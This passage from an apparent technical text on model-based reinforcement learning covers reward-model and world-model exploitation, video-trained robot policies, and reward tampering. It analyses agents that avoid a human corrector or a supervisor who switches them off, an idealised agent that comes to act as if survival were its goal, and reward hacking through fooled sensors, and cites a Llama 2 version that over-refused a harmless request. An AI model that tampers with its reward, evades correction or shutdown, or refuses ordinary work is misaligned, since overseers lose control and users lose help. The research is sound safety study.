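A planner can exploit a faulty reward model at every decision, but it can also use a corrected one from the next decision onwards. A trained policy keeps the effects of the old reward until further training removes them. Rahtz and colleagues trained their reward model in about an hour on one graphics processor, while their world model took about two weeks on eight. Their planner needed no training of its own.

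The advantage is smaller for planners that use a learned value function, because the value function also depends on the old reward. TD-MPC2 would have to relearn its value function after the reward changed, although it could do so from stored experience. Rahtz and colleagues avoided the problem by planning 100 steps ahead without a value function, but computing an episode of about 15 seconds of play took 15 minutes on 50 machines.

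Repeatedly replacing the reward model should reduce over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k stages and training a new reward model on fresh feedback for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is βd log k higher than with a single stage. The new reward models correct errors that appear outside the training data, but they don't remove the loss from random noise.

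It is hard to tell whether a new reward model is good enough. ReQueST can reveal some errors before deployment by asking a person about behaviour that the reward model scores highly, but only errors that the optimiser finds and the person recognises. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, however, the error on held-out sketches predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the sketched clips did not cover all the situations the agent encountered.

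## When the world model is wrong

Suppose the maze robot has a correct reward, 1 point for leaving through the exit, but its world model wrongly predicts that the robot can push through the solid wall beside it. The real route to the exit takes seven steps, and the imagined route through the wall takes three. With γ = 0.9, the planner values the real route at 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and the imagined one at 0.9², or 0.81, so the robot pushes against the wall. Model predictive control then plans again from the robot's actual position, which has not changed, and chooses the same push.

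This is *model exploitation*, which means choosing actions that look good only because the world model predicts their effects wrongly. A better reward model would not help, because the error is in the world model's predictions.

### What trial and error corrects

A Q-learning robot in the real maze might also start with too high an estimate for the push. After each failed attempt it is still in the same cell, so if it has already learned that the detour is worth 0.53, the algorithm moves the estimate for the push towards 0 + 0.9 × 0.53, or 0.48. Once that estimate falls below 0.53, the robot takes the detour. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a learned model lacks this correction. A policy trained only inside the model passes through the wall and collects the reward every time, so further training strengthens its preference for the push.

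The model-free agent has this protection because it acts in the real environment. If developers train it in an inaccurate hand-built simulator, it will exploit the simulator's errors, and if it learns only from fixed recordings, it never finds out that the push fails. A planner can also learn that the wall is solid if it keeps adding real experience to its world model's training data. Exploitation is most dangerous when real practice is too slow, expensive or risky, which is also when developers have the best reason to use a world model.

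### How often a model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the problem in terms of rankings. Write J_T(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π when the environment follows the transition rule T. A world model T̂ is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

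In the maze, π takes the detour and π′ pushes against the wall. A model that overestimated every policy by the same amount would be inaccurate but not exploitable.

By this definition, almost every imperfect model is exploitable. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes all small variations of at least one policy's action probabilities. Within such a set, a world model avoids exploitation only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the real dynamics do, or if all the policies are equally good under either the model or the real dynamics. Unless the real and predicted rewards always rise and fall together when the action probabilities change slightly, some small change raises one and lowers the other, so the model misranks the policies before and after that change. Almost every imperfect model remains exploitable even if the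 agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

Replacing the two transition rules in this definition with two reward functions gives a definition of reward hacking, which Skalse and colleagues formalised in 2022. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, then under mild conditions there is some imperfect reward function that never misranks them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that the same conditions do not guarantee that an imperfect world model with this property exists.

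The theorem does not say how large the misrankings are, and many will be too small to matter. A second result limits their size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest amount of probability that the world model misplaces for any state and action. The model and the real environment then never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions, as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

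The left side is the effective planning horizon. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, the highest possible total is 10 points, and the worst disagreement is about 0.8 points. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, the highest possible total is 100 points, and the worst disagreement is about 50 points. So a model that is never more than 1% wrong can be safe for short plans but provide no useful guarantee for long ones.

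The bound is useless for the maze robot. The robot's world model assigns probability 1 to a wrong prediction about a wall, so δ is 1 however accurate the model is on average.

### How errors build up along a path

A world model's average accuracy on single moves overstates its accuracy over several. If it predicts 87.6% of single moves correctly and its errors are independent, the probability that it predicts all ten moves of an imagined path correctly is 0.876¹⁰, or about 27%. At 97.2% accuracy per move, the probability is about 75%.

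Real errors are not independent. A model that predicts video generates each new frame from its own earlier frames, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The planner also does not choose its paths at random. A 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of cell and move, so a model that is wrong about a single wall could be 99.75% accurate. A random path would rarely run into that error, but the planner finds it whenever the error offers a shortcut.

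### When raters reward the mistake

Preference learning can make such an error worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two imagined clips that start in the same cell and end at the same goal. One takes seven steps through the corridors, and the other takes three by passing through a wall. A rater asked which clip does the task better may well choose the faster one.

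The reward model then raises its scores for the steps in that clip, including the push against the wall. As in the shut-door example, a reward model that ignores the outcome keeps giving the push a high score even after the world model is corrected. ReQueST's realism term would not catch the world model's error, because it measures likelihood under that same model.

The example is a thought experiment, and a careful rater might reject the impossible clip. Raters can also skip such pairs, as the labellers in Kazantzidis and colleagues' driving study did. Skipping keeps the mistake out of the reward but also discards the rater's discovery that the world model is wrong.

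### Asking which clip is more realistic

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose to use that discovery. Raters compare two imagined clips and say which is more physically realistic, and the program trains the world model on their answers. The method, *dynamics learning from human feedback*, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the total reward of a clip with the log-likelihood of the clip under the world model:

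$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\big(\ell(\sigma^1) - \ell(\sigma^2)\big)$$

For single-step clips, this simplifies to a ratio. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to staying put. The predicted probability that a rater will find staying put more realistic is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.2. If the rater chooses staying put, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.6, and training shifts probability from passing through to staying put.

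The same formula makes a demanding assumption about how raters judge random outcomes. If the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, raters would have to call the slip more realistic than the successful step in one comparison out of ten. If they always picked the successful step, the model would learn that the wheels never slip.

A preference also provides much less information than a recorded transition, because it only picks one of two outcomes, while the transition gives the complete next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the difference in four small puzzle environments, training world models from scratch. Models trained on about 1 million preference labels had similar or lower error than models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Results varied by puzzle, and on a 5 × 5 sliding puzzle the preference-trained model was far more accurate. At the pace of the rater in Christiano and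 colleagues' backflip experiment, a million labels would take roughly 1,100 hours.

RENEW, the practical version, starts from a world model that already exists and asks only about its weak points.

1. Three networks, trained on recordings, predict the next state. Their disagreement marks the transitions that the data cover poorly.
2. The program draws starting states in proportion to that disagreement and chooses actions at random.
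3. The world model generates several possible next states for each action. The rater picks the most realistic, and the program pairs it with each of the others.
4. The networks train on these pairs. The program then recalculates the disagreement and begins another round.

The main test was to repair neural-network world models of mazes, each first trained on 500 recorded transitions. The repair used 1,600 labels, which would take less than two hours to collect at the backflip rater's pace. The comparison method used the same number of labels but drew its starting states evenly. The table shows the share of single moves predicted correctly. It also shows the chance of predicting every step of a ten-step path correctly, calculated from that share by assuming that errors are independent.

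| Maze | Before | Untargeted repair | RENEW | Ten steps right, before | Ten steps right, RENEW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% | 17% | 70% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% | 27% | 75% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 27% | 56% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 28% | 59% |

RENEW came out ahead at every size, although the confidence intervals overlap for the two larger mazes.

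Untargeted questions can even make the world model worse. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, 100,000 untargeted labels raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while the same number of targeted labels lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that training on evenly drawn questions overwrites predictions that were already right. Their method uses no original recordings during the repair, so nothing in the training data preserves those predictions.

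In two simple control tasks with continuous states, a car on a hill and a swinging two-part arm, evenly drawn questions gave lower errors than targeted ones when the rater compared two outcomes at a time. Disagreement between networks seems to be a less reliable sign of error in these tasks. As with reward models, the networks may also make the same mistake.

All of these answers came from a synthetic oracle, not from people. The oracle had access to the true next state and chose whichever prediction was closer to it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method a weaker form of supervised learning. They favor human raters because, they argue, people notice at once when an object passes through a wall or vanishes. That is plausible for gross errors, but people may be much worse at judging how far a box slides.

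The experiments also did not test exploitation directly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, but did not run a planner or train a policy on any repaired model. In a 10 × 10 maze, an error rate of 2.8% could still leave about eleven moves predicted wrongly, and one that leads through a wall near the exit is enough for a planner to exploit. A test would have to compare a planner's predicted reward with its actual reward, before and after the repair.

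### Staying away from uncertain predictions

The standard remedy is again pessimism, this time about the world model's doubtful predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues name two methods from 2020, both for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here u(s, a) measures the model's uncertainty, for example the disagreement between several networks, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In MOReL, when the uncertainty of a step exceeds a threshold, the imagined trajectory ends in a bad state that the agent cannot leave.

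Either method can keep the maze robot from choosing the shortcut if its networks make different predictions about the wall. With an uncertainty of 1 for the push and λ = 0.5, the penalty lowers the shortcut's value from 0.81 to 0.31, so the planner chooses the detour, which has a value of 0.53. MOReL would end the imagined trajectory at the wall, so the robot would also take the detour.

Suppose there is an unlocked door in place of the wall, but no recording shows anyone using it. The networks may disagree just as much, in which case the robot will always take the long way round. The remedy therefore makes the agent give up good plans along with false ones. An agent that can practise safely might do better with the opposite rule. Older algorithms such as R-Max send the agent towards uncertain states, where it can learn from real experience whether there is a door.

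RENEW would use a person's judgment about the door, which would keep going through it available as an option. But a rater can judge only whether an outcome is realistic, and passing through a closed door may look as realistic as being stopped by it. The penalty needs no raters and applies to every uncertain step, so it is probably the safer choice when there are few labels or the errors are subtle.

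### Accurate predictions and good decisions

A world model usually learns to predict the next state as accurately as possible, averaged over the training data, but a planner needs accuracy about the few transitions that determine which plan is best. Researchers call this difference *objective mismatch*. For example, a maze model that is wrong about ten remote corners is less accurate overall than one that is wrong only about a wall beside the exit, but it may produce better plans.

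In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a large video model that predicts what cameras will show after each action of a real robot arm, and trained it further on expert demonstrations. Its videos became much closer to real recordings on all five quality measures. The researchers then used the model to replay 50 recorded sequences in which the arm touched an object. The real robot had failed in 20 of them, but the model showed a success in 11 of those 20. It had been trained almost entirely on successes, so it had learned that attempts tend to work.

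Adding recordings of the robot's own attempts, including the failed ones, cut the false successes from 11 to 1. The model also became slightly too pessimistic, missing 4 of the 30 real successes, up from 2. This trade-off is good for a policy that trains in the model, because a false success rewards the policy for a useless action.

MuZero avoids part of the mismatch because its model predicts only what the search needs, but this works best when the reward is fixed. If people later told a MuZero robot to stay off the carpet, its hidden state might not encode where the carpet is, because the old reward never depended on it.

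Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, apply the idea to human feedback for language models, where the mismatch involves the reward model, the policy and the tests that developers use to judge the result. The reward model typically gets only 60 to 75% of held-out choices right. Lambert and Calandra argue that a rising reward doesn't guarantee a better model, though developers tend to assume it does. One of their examples is a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it treated ending a computer program as violence.

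A model-based agent trained on preferences is exposed to errors in both its world model and its reward model, because its planner searches for plans that score highly and can find ones that either model overrates. This can happen even when the world model does well on held-out transitions and the reward model does well on held-out choices, since neither test includes the plans that the planner finds.

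### Robots trained in generated video

Since 2025, several groups have trained robot policies inside large video models, which provides a practical test of these problems. The policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A learned judge decides whether each imagined attempt succeeds. The judges in the systems below learned from success labels or came from general-purpose models, and none learned from comparisons between clips.

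*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in imagined episodes of up to 40 steps, with GPT-4o as the judge. It then tested the policy 50 times per task on a real robot arm, against the starting policy and one trained in a conventional hand-built simulator.

| Task | Starting policy | Hand-built simulator | Video world model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
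| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Practice in the video model produced large gains on the eggplant tasks, even though the policy had not practised these exact tasks there, while the simulator contained copies of them. But practice in the video model brought no improvement on closing the drawer, and the policy trained in the simulator did better. That policy also received a different reward, which gave credit for partial progress, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of where each policy practised.

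Extra training from a picture of the test scene raised the success rate on the drawer to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at other tasks. Updating the video model with about 100 real attempts per task raised it to 95%. Sharma and colleagues also report that GPT-4o sometimes misjudges success, and they warn that policies may exploit unrealistic physics in the video model.

Several other groups directly observed model errors that a policy could exploit. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but fails on the real robot. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that video models often show a near miss as a success, for example when the gripper closes slightly beside the object. Training on such videos gives a policy no signal to correct its aim.

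Both groups update the video model as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues also start some imagined episodes shortly before a critical moment, often one where the current policy fails, so that fewer model errors build up before it. In a standard set of simulated tasks, their method raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training directly in the task environment with the same limit of 2,500 episodes reached 44.6%, so training in an imperfect model can still help when episodes in the task environment are scarce.

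World-VLA-Loop trains its video model on near misses as well as successes and has it predict the reward along with the images. On a real robot arm, the first round of training raised the success rate by 23.4 percentage points for placing a cup and 13.3 for pushing a cube. A second round with the updated video model brought the total gains to 36.7 and 26.6 points. But the predicted reward for pushing the cube matched the real outcome in only 78% of test cases.

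Imagined data account for only part of the improvement in such loops. Guo and colleagues improved their policy by 39.2 percentage points on tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard, and attribute 11.6 of those points to the generated videos. Most of the gain came with the real attempts, which the robot had to make anyway to correct the video model.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, adapt the uncertainty penalty to video. A separate network estimates how unreliable each short piece of generated video is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program reduces the reward accordingly:

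$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where H is the estimated unreliability and α the strength of the penalty. If H is 0.6, an α of 0.3 removes 18% of the reward and an α of 1 removes 60%. The weaker penalty worked best in two groups of simulated tasks and the stronger one in a third, where the video errors were worse. With too strong a penalty, the policy also loses useful practice. The right setting is hard to know without testing policies in the target environment, which is what the world model was supposed to spare the developers.

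On a real humanoid robot, the HaWMPO policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at two tasks, compared with 27 for the starting policy and 29 for a policy trained with WoVR. These differences could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Developers can also use a video model to check a policy before running it on a robot, but the predicted success rate may be far off. In *PiL-World* (2026), the gap between imagined and real success averaged 63.2 percentage points for Ctrl-World, the video model that Guo and colleagues started from, and 12.0 points for the paper's own model. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that such predictions are still useful for ranking policies, and in *PiL-World* the correlation between imagined and real success was 0.94. But a ranking may become unreliable once developers train a policy to score well in the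 same model, because the training favours whatever the model overrates.

In driving, a wrong prediction can injure someone. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. *StressDream* (2026) tries to expose dangers in advance by steering a video model towards failures described in words, so that developers can choose actions that stay safe even in the worst imagined future. Its detailed driving results cover how well the videos match the descriptions and how realistic they look, but they do not show that a car drives more safely. Someone also has to think of a failure before the model can generate it.

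## Incentives to tamper with rewards and sensors

An agent with an accurate world model and an accurate reward model can still fail, because some physical device has to compute the reward. For example, the maze robot might get its point for leaving when a sensor at the exit sends a signal to a program. A robot that could wave a piece of card in front of the sensor, or rewrite the program, would collect the point without leaving.

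Both tricks are forms of *reward tampering*. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program, from tampering with its inputs, such as triggering the sensor with a card. Ordinary over-optimisation, in which an agent finds a plan that the reward model happens to overrate, is not reward tampering because the agent has tampered with neither.

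Some real cases resemble reward tampering. Certain versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player use a special sequence of moves to run arbitrary code, and so set the score. In a 1950s experiment, rats that could stimulate their brain's pleasure centre by pressing a button forgot to eat and sleep.

A model-based agent can discover ways to tamper more easily because its planner can predict the result of tampering it has never tried, whereas a Q-learning agent must first tamper by accident. But a world model also makes possible a remedy that is the strongest theoretical reason to expect model-based agents to be safer.

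### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called the remedy "model lookahead". A planner predicts the states its actions will lead to, so developers can base the reward on those predictions before the agent acts. The original reward function can then penalise a plan to replace it, which it could no longer do after the agent had replaced it. The paper compares this to a person who doesn't want to become addicted to a drug, even though they would probably enjoy it once they had taken it.

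According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose such a solution, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite their own code. They call it current-reward-function optimisation. If θ_i is the reward function in force at step i, an ordinary agent and a current-reward agent at step t maximise different sums:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(s_i;\theta_i) \qquad\qquad \text{current-reward: } \sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(s_i;\theta_t)$$

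The ordinary agent predicts which rewards it will observe. The current-reward agent predicts only the states and scores them itself.

The standard example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want only diamonds in the goal area, but the agent starts with the wrong reward function, which gives 1 point for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A person stands on one square and corrects both rewards when the agent visits. Each time the agent steps on one of two other squares, the reward for rocks or for diamonds switches between −1 and 1.

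Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. The table gives the reward for the final step of three plans.

| Plan | Ordinary agent's score | Current-reward agent's score | Intended reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deliver the two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Step on the diamond switch, then deliver everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the person, then deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The ordinary agent tampers because, after flipping the switch, it observes a point for each of the three objects. The current reward function still subtracts a point for the diamond, so the same plan scores only 1 under it. Delivering only the rocks would score 2 whether or not the agent flips the switch, so the tampering itself earns nothing.

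However, the plan that the current-reward agent ranks highest is the worst of the three by the intended reward. Scoring future outcomes with the current reward function protects that function from the agent but does not correct its errors. The person has to correct them, and the agent might avoid the person.

### Accepting or avoiding corrections

A current-reward agent replans at every step using the reward function it has at that step. After that function is corrected, the agent may push the rocks back out of the goal area to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such a reversal time-inconsistent, and they describe one version of the agent that accounts for future reversals and another that ignores them.

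Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent gets 1 point for every step that a rock is in the goal area. The agent can deliver a rock at step 8 by taking the direct route, which crosses the person's square, or at step 10 by going around the person.

The version that ignores future changes values the direct route at 13 points and the detour at 11, so it takes the direct route. The person corrects its reward function along the way, and the agent then plans to deliver the diamond. The other version predicts the correction and the change of plan. If the diamond would also arrive at step 8, the direct route is worth −13 points under its current reward function, so it takes the detour and keeps the wrong reward function. Optimal agents of the two kinds also behave this way in Everitt and colleagues' grid world.

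The version that ignores changes to the reward function is also easier to program. For each candidate policy, it predicts the states that would follow, adds up their rewards under the current function, and follows the policy with the highest total. To account for changes, the program must work backwards from the last step and calculate what the agent would do in every state under every possible reward function.

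Liu and colleagues' MPC planner already resembles the simpler version. It scores imagined trajectories with the latest reward model, which people keep correcting, and it does not predict those corrections. But a world model alone does not prevent tampering. MuZero's model learns to predict the rewards the agent will observe, so if its training data include successful tampering, its search can find a plan to tamper. A value function trained on observed rewards can have the same effect.

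Ignoring changes also has a drawback, because the agent would walk over a switch on its shortest route and change its reward function by accident. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. Adding an explicit penalty for replacing the reward function to model lookahead could make an agent favour protection. If the penalty applied to every change, the agent could escape it by avoiding the person.

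Neither version has a reason to seek a correction, so both would keep delivering rocks if the person stood far from the route. In an alternative that Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. Tampering with the feedback cannot change that function, but honest feedback helps the agent learn it. In the grid world, this agent visits the person as soon as possible if it knows that the person's corrections are trustworthy.

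Direct learning depends on a correct model of how feedback relates to the intended reward, such as the Bradley-Terry model. The agent never observes the intended reward, so developers have to specify this model. If the model is wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent that values information might also obtain it in harmful ways, for instance by interrogating the user.

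Another option does not require specifying this model, provided the agent can learn how people update its reward function. The agent predicts which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function. In the grid world, the safe policy could be to walk to the person and stay there. The agent would predict that the person would have asked for diamonds, and would deliver them. The agent needs a good causal model of people's behaviour, and it may ignore a real correction that the person would not have made under the safe policy.

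### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues support these claims with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means one thing may influence another. The agent can get more reward by changing something only if a path of arrows leads from a decision, through that thing, to a reward.

An ordinary agent's first action can affect its next reward by changing the next reward function, along the path A₁ → θ₂ → R₂. Current-reward optimisation uses θ₁ to score all later states, which removes the arrow from θ₂ to the reward. If the agent accounts for its later choices, a longer path remains, A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. By protecting its current reward function, the agent ensures that its next action will serve that function. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function does not have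 this longer path.

A missing path rules out an incentive, but an existing path shows only that one is possible, because an arrow means that one variable may influence another. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the highest possible reward, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the diagram still contains the path. A diagram therefore cannot show that an agent will tamper, or how strong its incentive would be.

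The proof of absence is also only as good as the reasons for leaving arrows out. For the current-reward agents, Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people or agents can inspect it, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, an agent that accounts for changes might alter its reward function to learn something from the user's reaction.
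- It scores states of the world and not future reward functions. A penalty for replacing the reward function would break this assumption.

The version that ignores changes does not need the assumption about information. Everitt and colleagues also analyse what would help an agent maximise its stated objective, but this does not show whether a trained network pursues that objective.

### What agents learn without a world model

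A model-free agent trained on observed rewards does not separately predict the next state, so a program cannot score that prediction with today's reward function. In the grid world, a Q-learning agent might step on the diamond switch by chance, deliver a diamond and observe a point. Q-learning then passes some of this value back to the step onto the switch, so the agent learns to tamper without representing what the switch does.

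*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) states that scoring simulated futures probably requires a model-based agent and leaves a model-free version as an open question. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes current-reward optimisation as a method for model-based agents.

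The boundary may be less sharp than this suggests. PEBBLE, for example, is model-free but rescores its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. A step onto the switch would then get its score from the same function as every other step, so the change would not appear to benefit the agent. This only works if the program can record the relevant states and rescore them, which an agent that receives only a stream of numbers cannot do.

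Model-free algorithms also differ in how they respond when someone changes their future actions. Correcting the reward function has a similar effect, since it changes how the agent acts later. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces their chosen action. They compared Q-learning, Sarsa and evolution strategies. Sarsa is related to Q-learning but updates its estimates with a particular next action instead of the best one, while evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward.

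| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Response to interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, "virtual" version | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, "empirical" version | The action that was carried out | May avoid situations where they happen |
| Evolution strategies | None | May also adjust the policy so as not to trigger them |

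Suppose the maze robot is four steps from the exit along a corridor where a supervisor switches it off in half of all runs, and six steps away by a detour. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning values the corridor at 0.9³, or 0.73, and the detour at 0.9⁵, or 0.59. These values assume that the robot will take the best action after each step, so the supervisor does not affect them, as long as the program records switching off as the action taken. The empirical version of Sarsa includes the runs that end early and values the corridor at only 0.36. Because the detour now has the higher value, the robot learns to avoid its supervisor.

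Earlier researchers had suspected that whether an algorithm learns to avoid its supervisor depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following. Both versions of Sarsa learn about that policy, but only one avoids the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt point out that ignoring interventions can also be harmful, because an agent that ignores them will not learn to avoid damage that prevents it from carrying out its actions.

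Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to its reward function in the same way. The agent would then be less likely to resist correction, but it could still tamper. The Q-learning robot that walks past its supervisor will still learn to wave a card at the exit sensor if that raises the reward it observes.

### Fooling the camera

Current-reward optimisation does not prevent the trick with the card either. It keeps the agent from gaining by changing the reward function, but the card changes the function's input.

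In another version of the grid world, the agent sees only four squares near it, and the reward is the number of diamonds visible in the goal area. One square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The plan with the highest reward is to collect four fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. The current reward function does not penalize this plan, because it has always rewarded images of diamonds.

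This differs from model exploitation because the world model correctly predicts that the camera will show four diamonds. Making the world model more accurate would only help the planner find such plans. The problem affects many of the systems described so far. Christiano and colleagues' reward model scores observations, and the robot policies trained in generated video get their rewards from images. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes.

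Having the agent and the reward function share a camera provides some protection against tampering, because covering the lens also deprives the agent of information it may need. The agent loses no information by covering a camera that only the reward function uses.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined the extreme case. Their *delusion box* is a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can rewrite it at any time:

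$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the world sends, d is the program the agent has chosen and $o_t$ is what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which differ only in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Observed reward | Sets the reward to its maximum |
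| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as early as possible | Generates the shortest observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Generates a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge of its environment | Avoids using it all the time |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it assigns the probability p to this and expects an average reward of r̄ per step without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth more than p. Not using it is worth less than p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent gets the maximum reward whenever there is no box. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

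$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold rises from about 67% at an average reward of 0.5 to about 91% at 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain.

Even a reinforcement-learning agent that knew its environment perfectly would use the box from the start. Ring and Orseau also note that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program would not prevent this, although it uses current-reward optimisation. The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone because it cannot learn about the outside world from output it generated itself. This theoretical exception is not a practical remedy, since people usually want agents to do something other than learn.

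The reinforcement-learning agent can keep observing the world while the box supplies its reward. Ring and Orseau argue that in a variant where the environment can modify the agent's code, the agent comes to behave as if survival were its only goal, because a change to that code is the only remaining threat to its reward. They present these results as arguments about idealised agents and do not claim to have proved all of them rigorously.

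### Rewarding beliefs instead of images

A reward function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input could in principle detect the pictures on the lens. In the grid world, it could give reward only if the agent takes the exact steps that push the real diamond into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably completes the task, but a developer would already need to know what the agent should do in order to write it.

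Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical way to use the history. The agent's world model has to keep track of things the camera does not currently show, because they affect later observations. The model's *belief state* summarises what the agent has inferred from everything it has seen and done. Hibbard's *model-based utility functions* score this belief state instead of the latest image. A planner that simulates taping four pictures to the lens would then predict an image with four diamonds but a belief state in which the real diamond has not moved, so the plan would gain nothing.

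In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that model-based utility functions need an accurate model. He replies that an agent with a bad model has more basic problems, and gives the example that he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

However, a model that predicts images accurately may not keep track of the real diamond. In the grid world, adding a fifth fake diamond clears the lens, so the agent may see the real diamond again. Training the model to predict observations therefore encourages it to retain the real diamond's position. If the fake diamonds could never be removed from the lens, that position would not affect future images, and the model could discard it. The belief state would then lack the information the reward function needs.

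Belief-based rewards also tie the reward function to one world model. Suppose a belief state is two numbers, and the reward function treats the first as the probability that the diamond is in the goal area. A belief of (0.9, 0.1) earns 0.9. If retraining the world model swaps the two positions, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and earns 0.1, although nothing in the world has changed. The planner would now try to keep the diamond out of the goal area. Developers who repair a world model, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose, would have to check or retrain any reward model that uses its internal states.

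Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that accounts for such updates may have an incentive to keep its world model unchanged, just as it may protect its reward function. An agent that ignores them has no such incentive, provided that its reward function is fixed and its world model affects the world only through its actions.

### Translating a latent state into human concepts

A reward function based on a belief state must interpret that state correctly, even if the state is stable and accurate. People can look at an image and say whether it shows a diamond, but a latent state is a long list of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them represent the diamond's position.

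One approach is to train a second network on human judgements to read the latent state. People watch clips and say whether the diamond is in the goal area or which clip they prefer, and the network learns to give the same answers. It could do this by tracking where the diamond is or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two methods give the same answers unless the agent has tampered with the camera.

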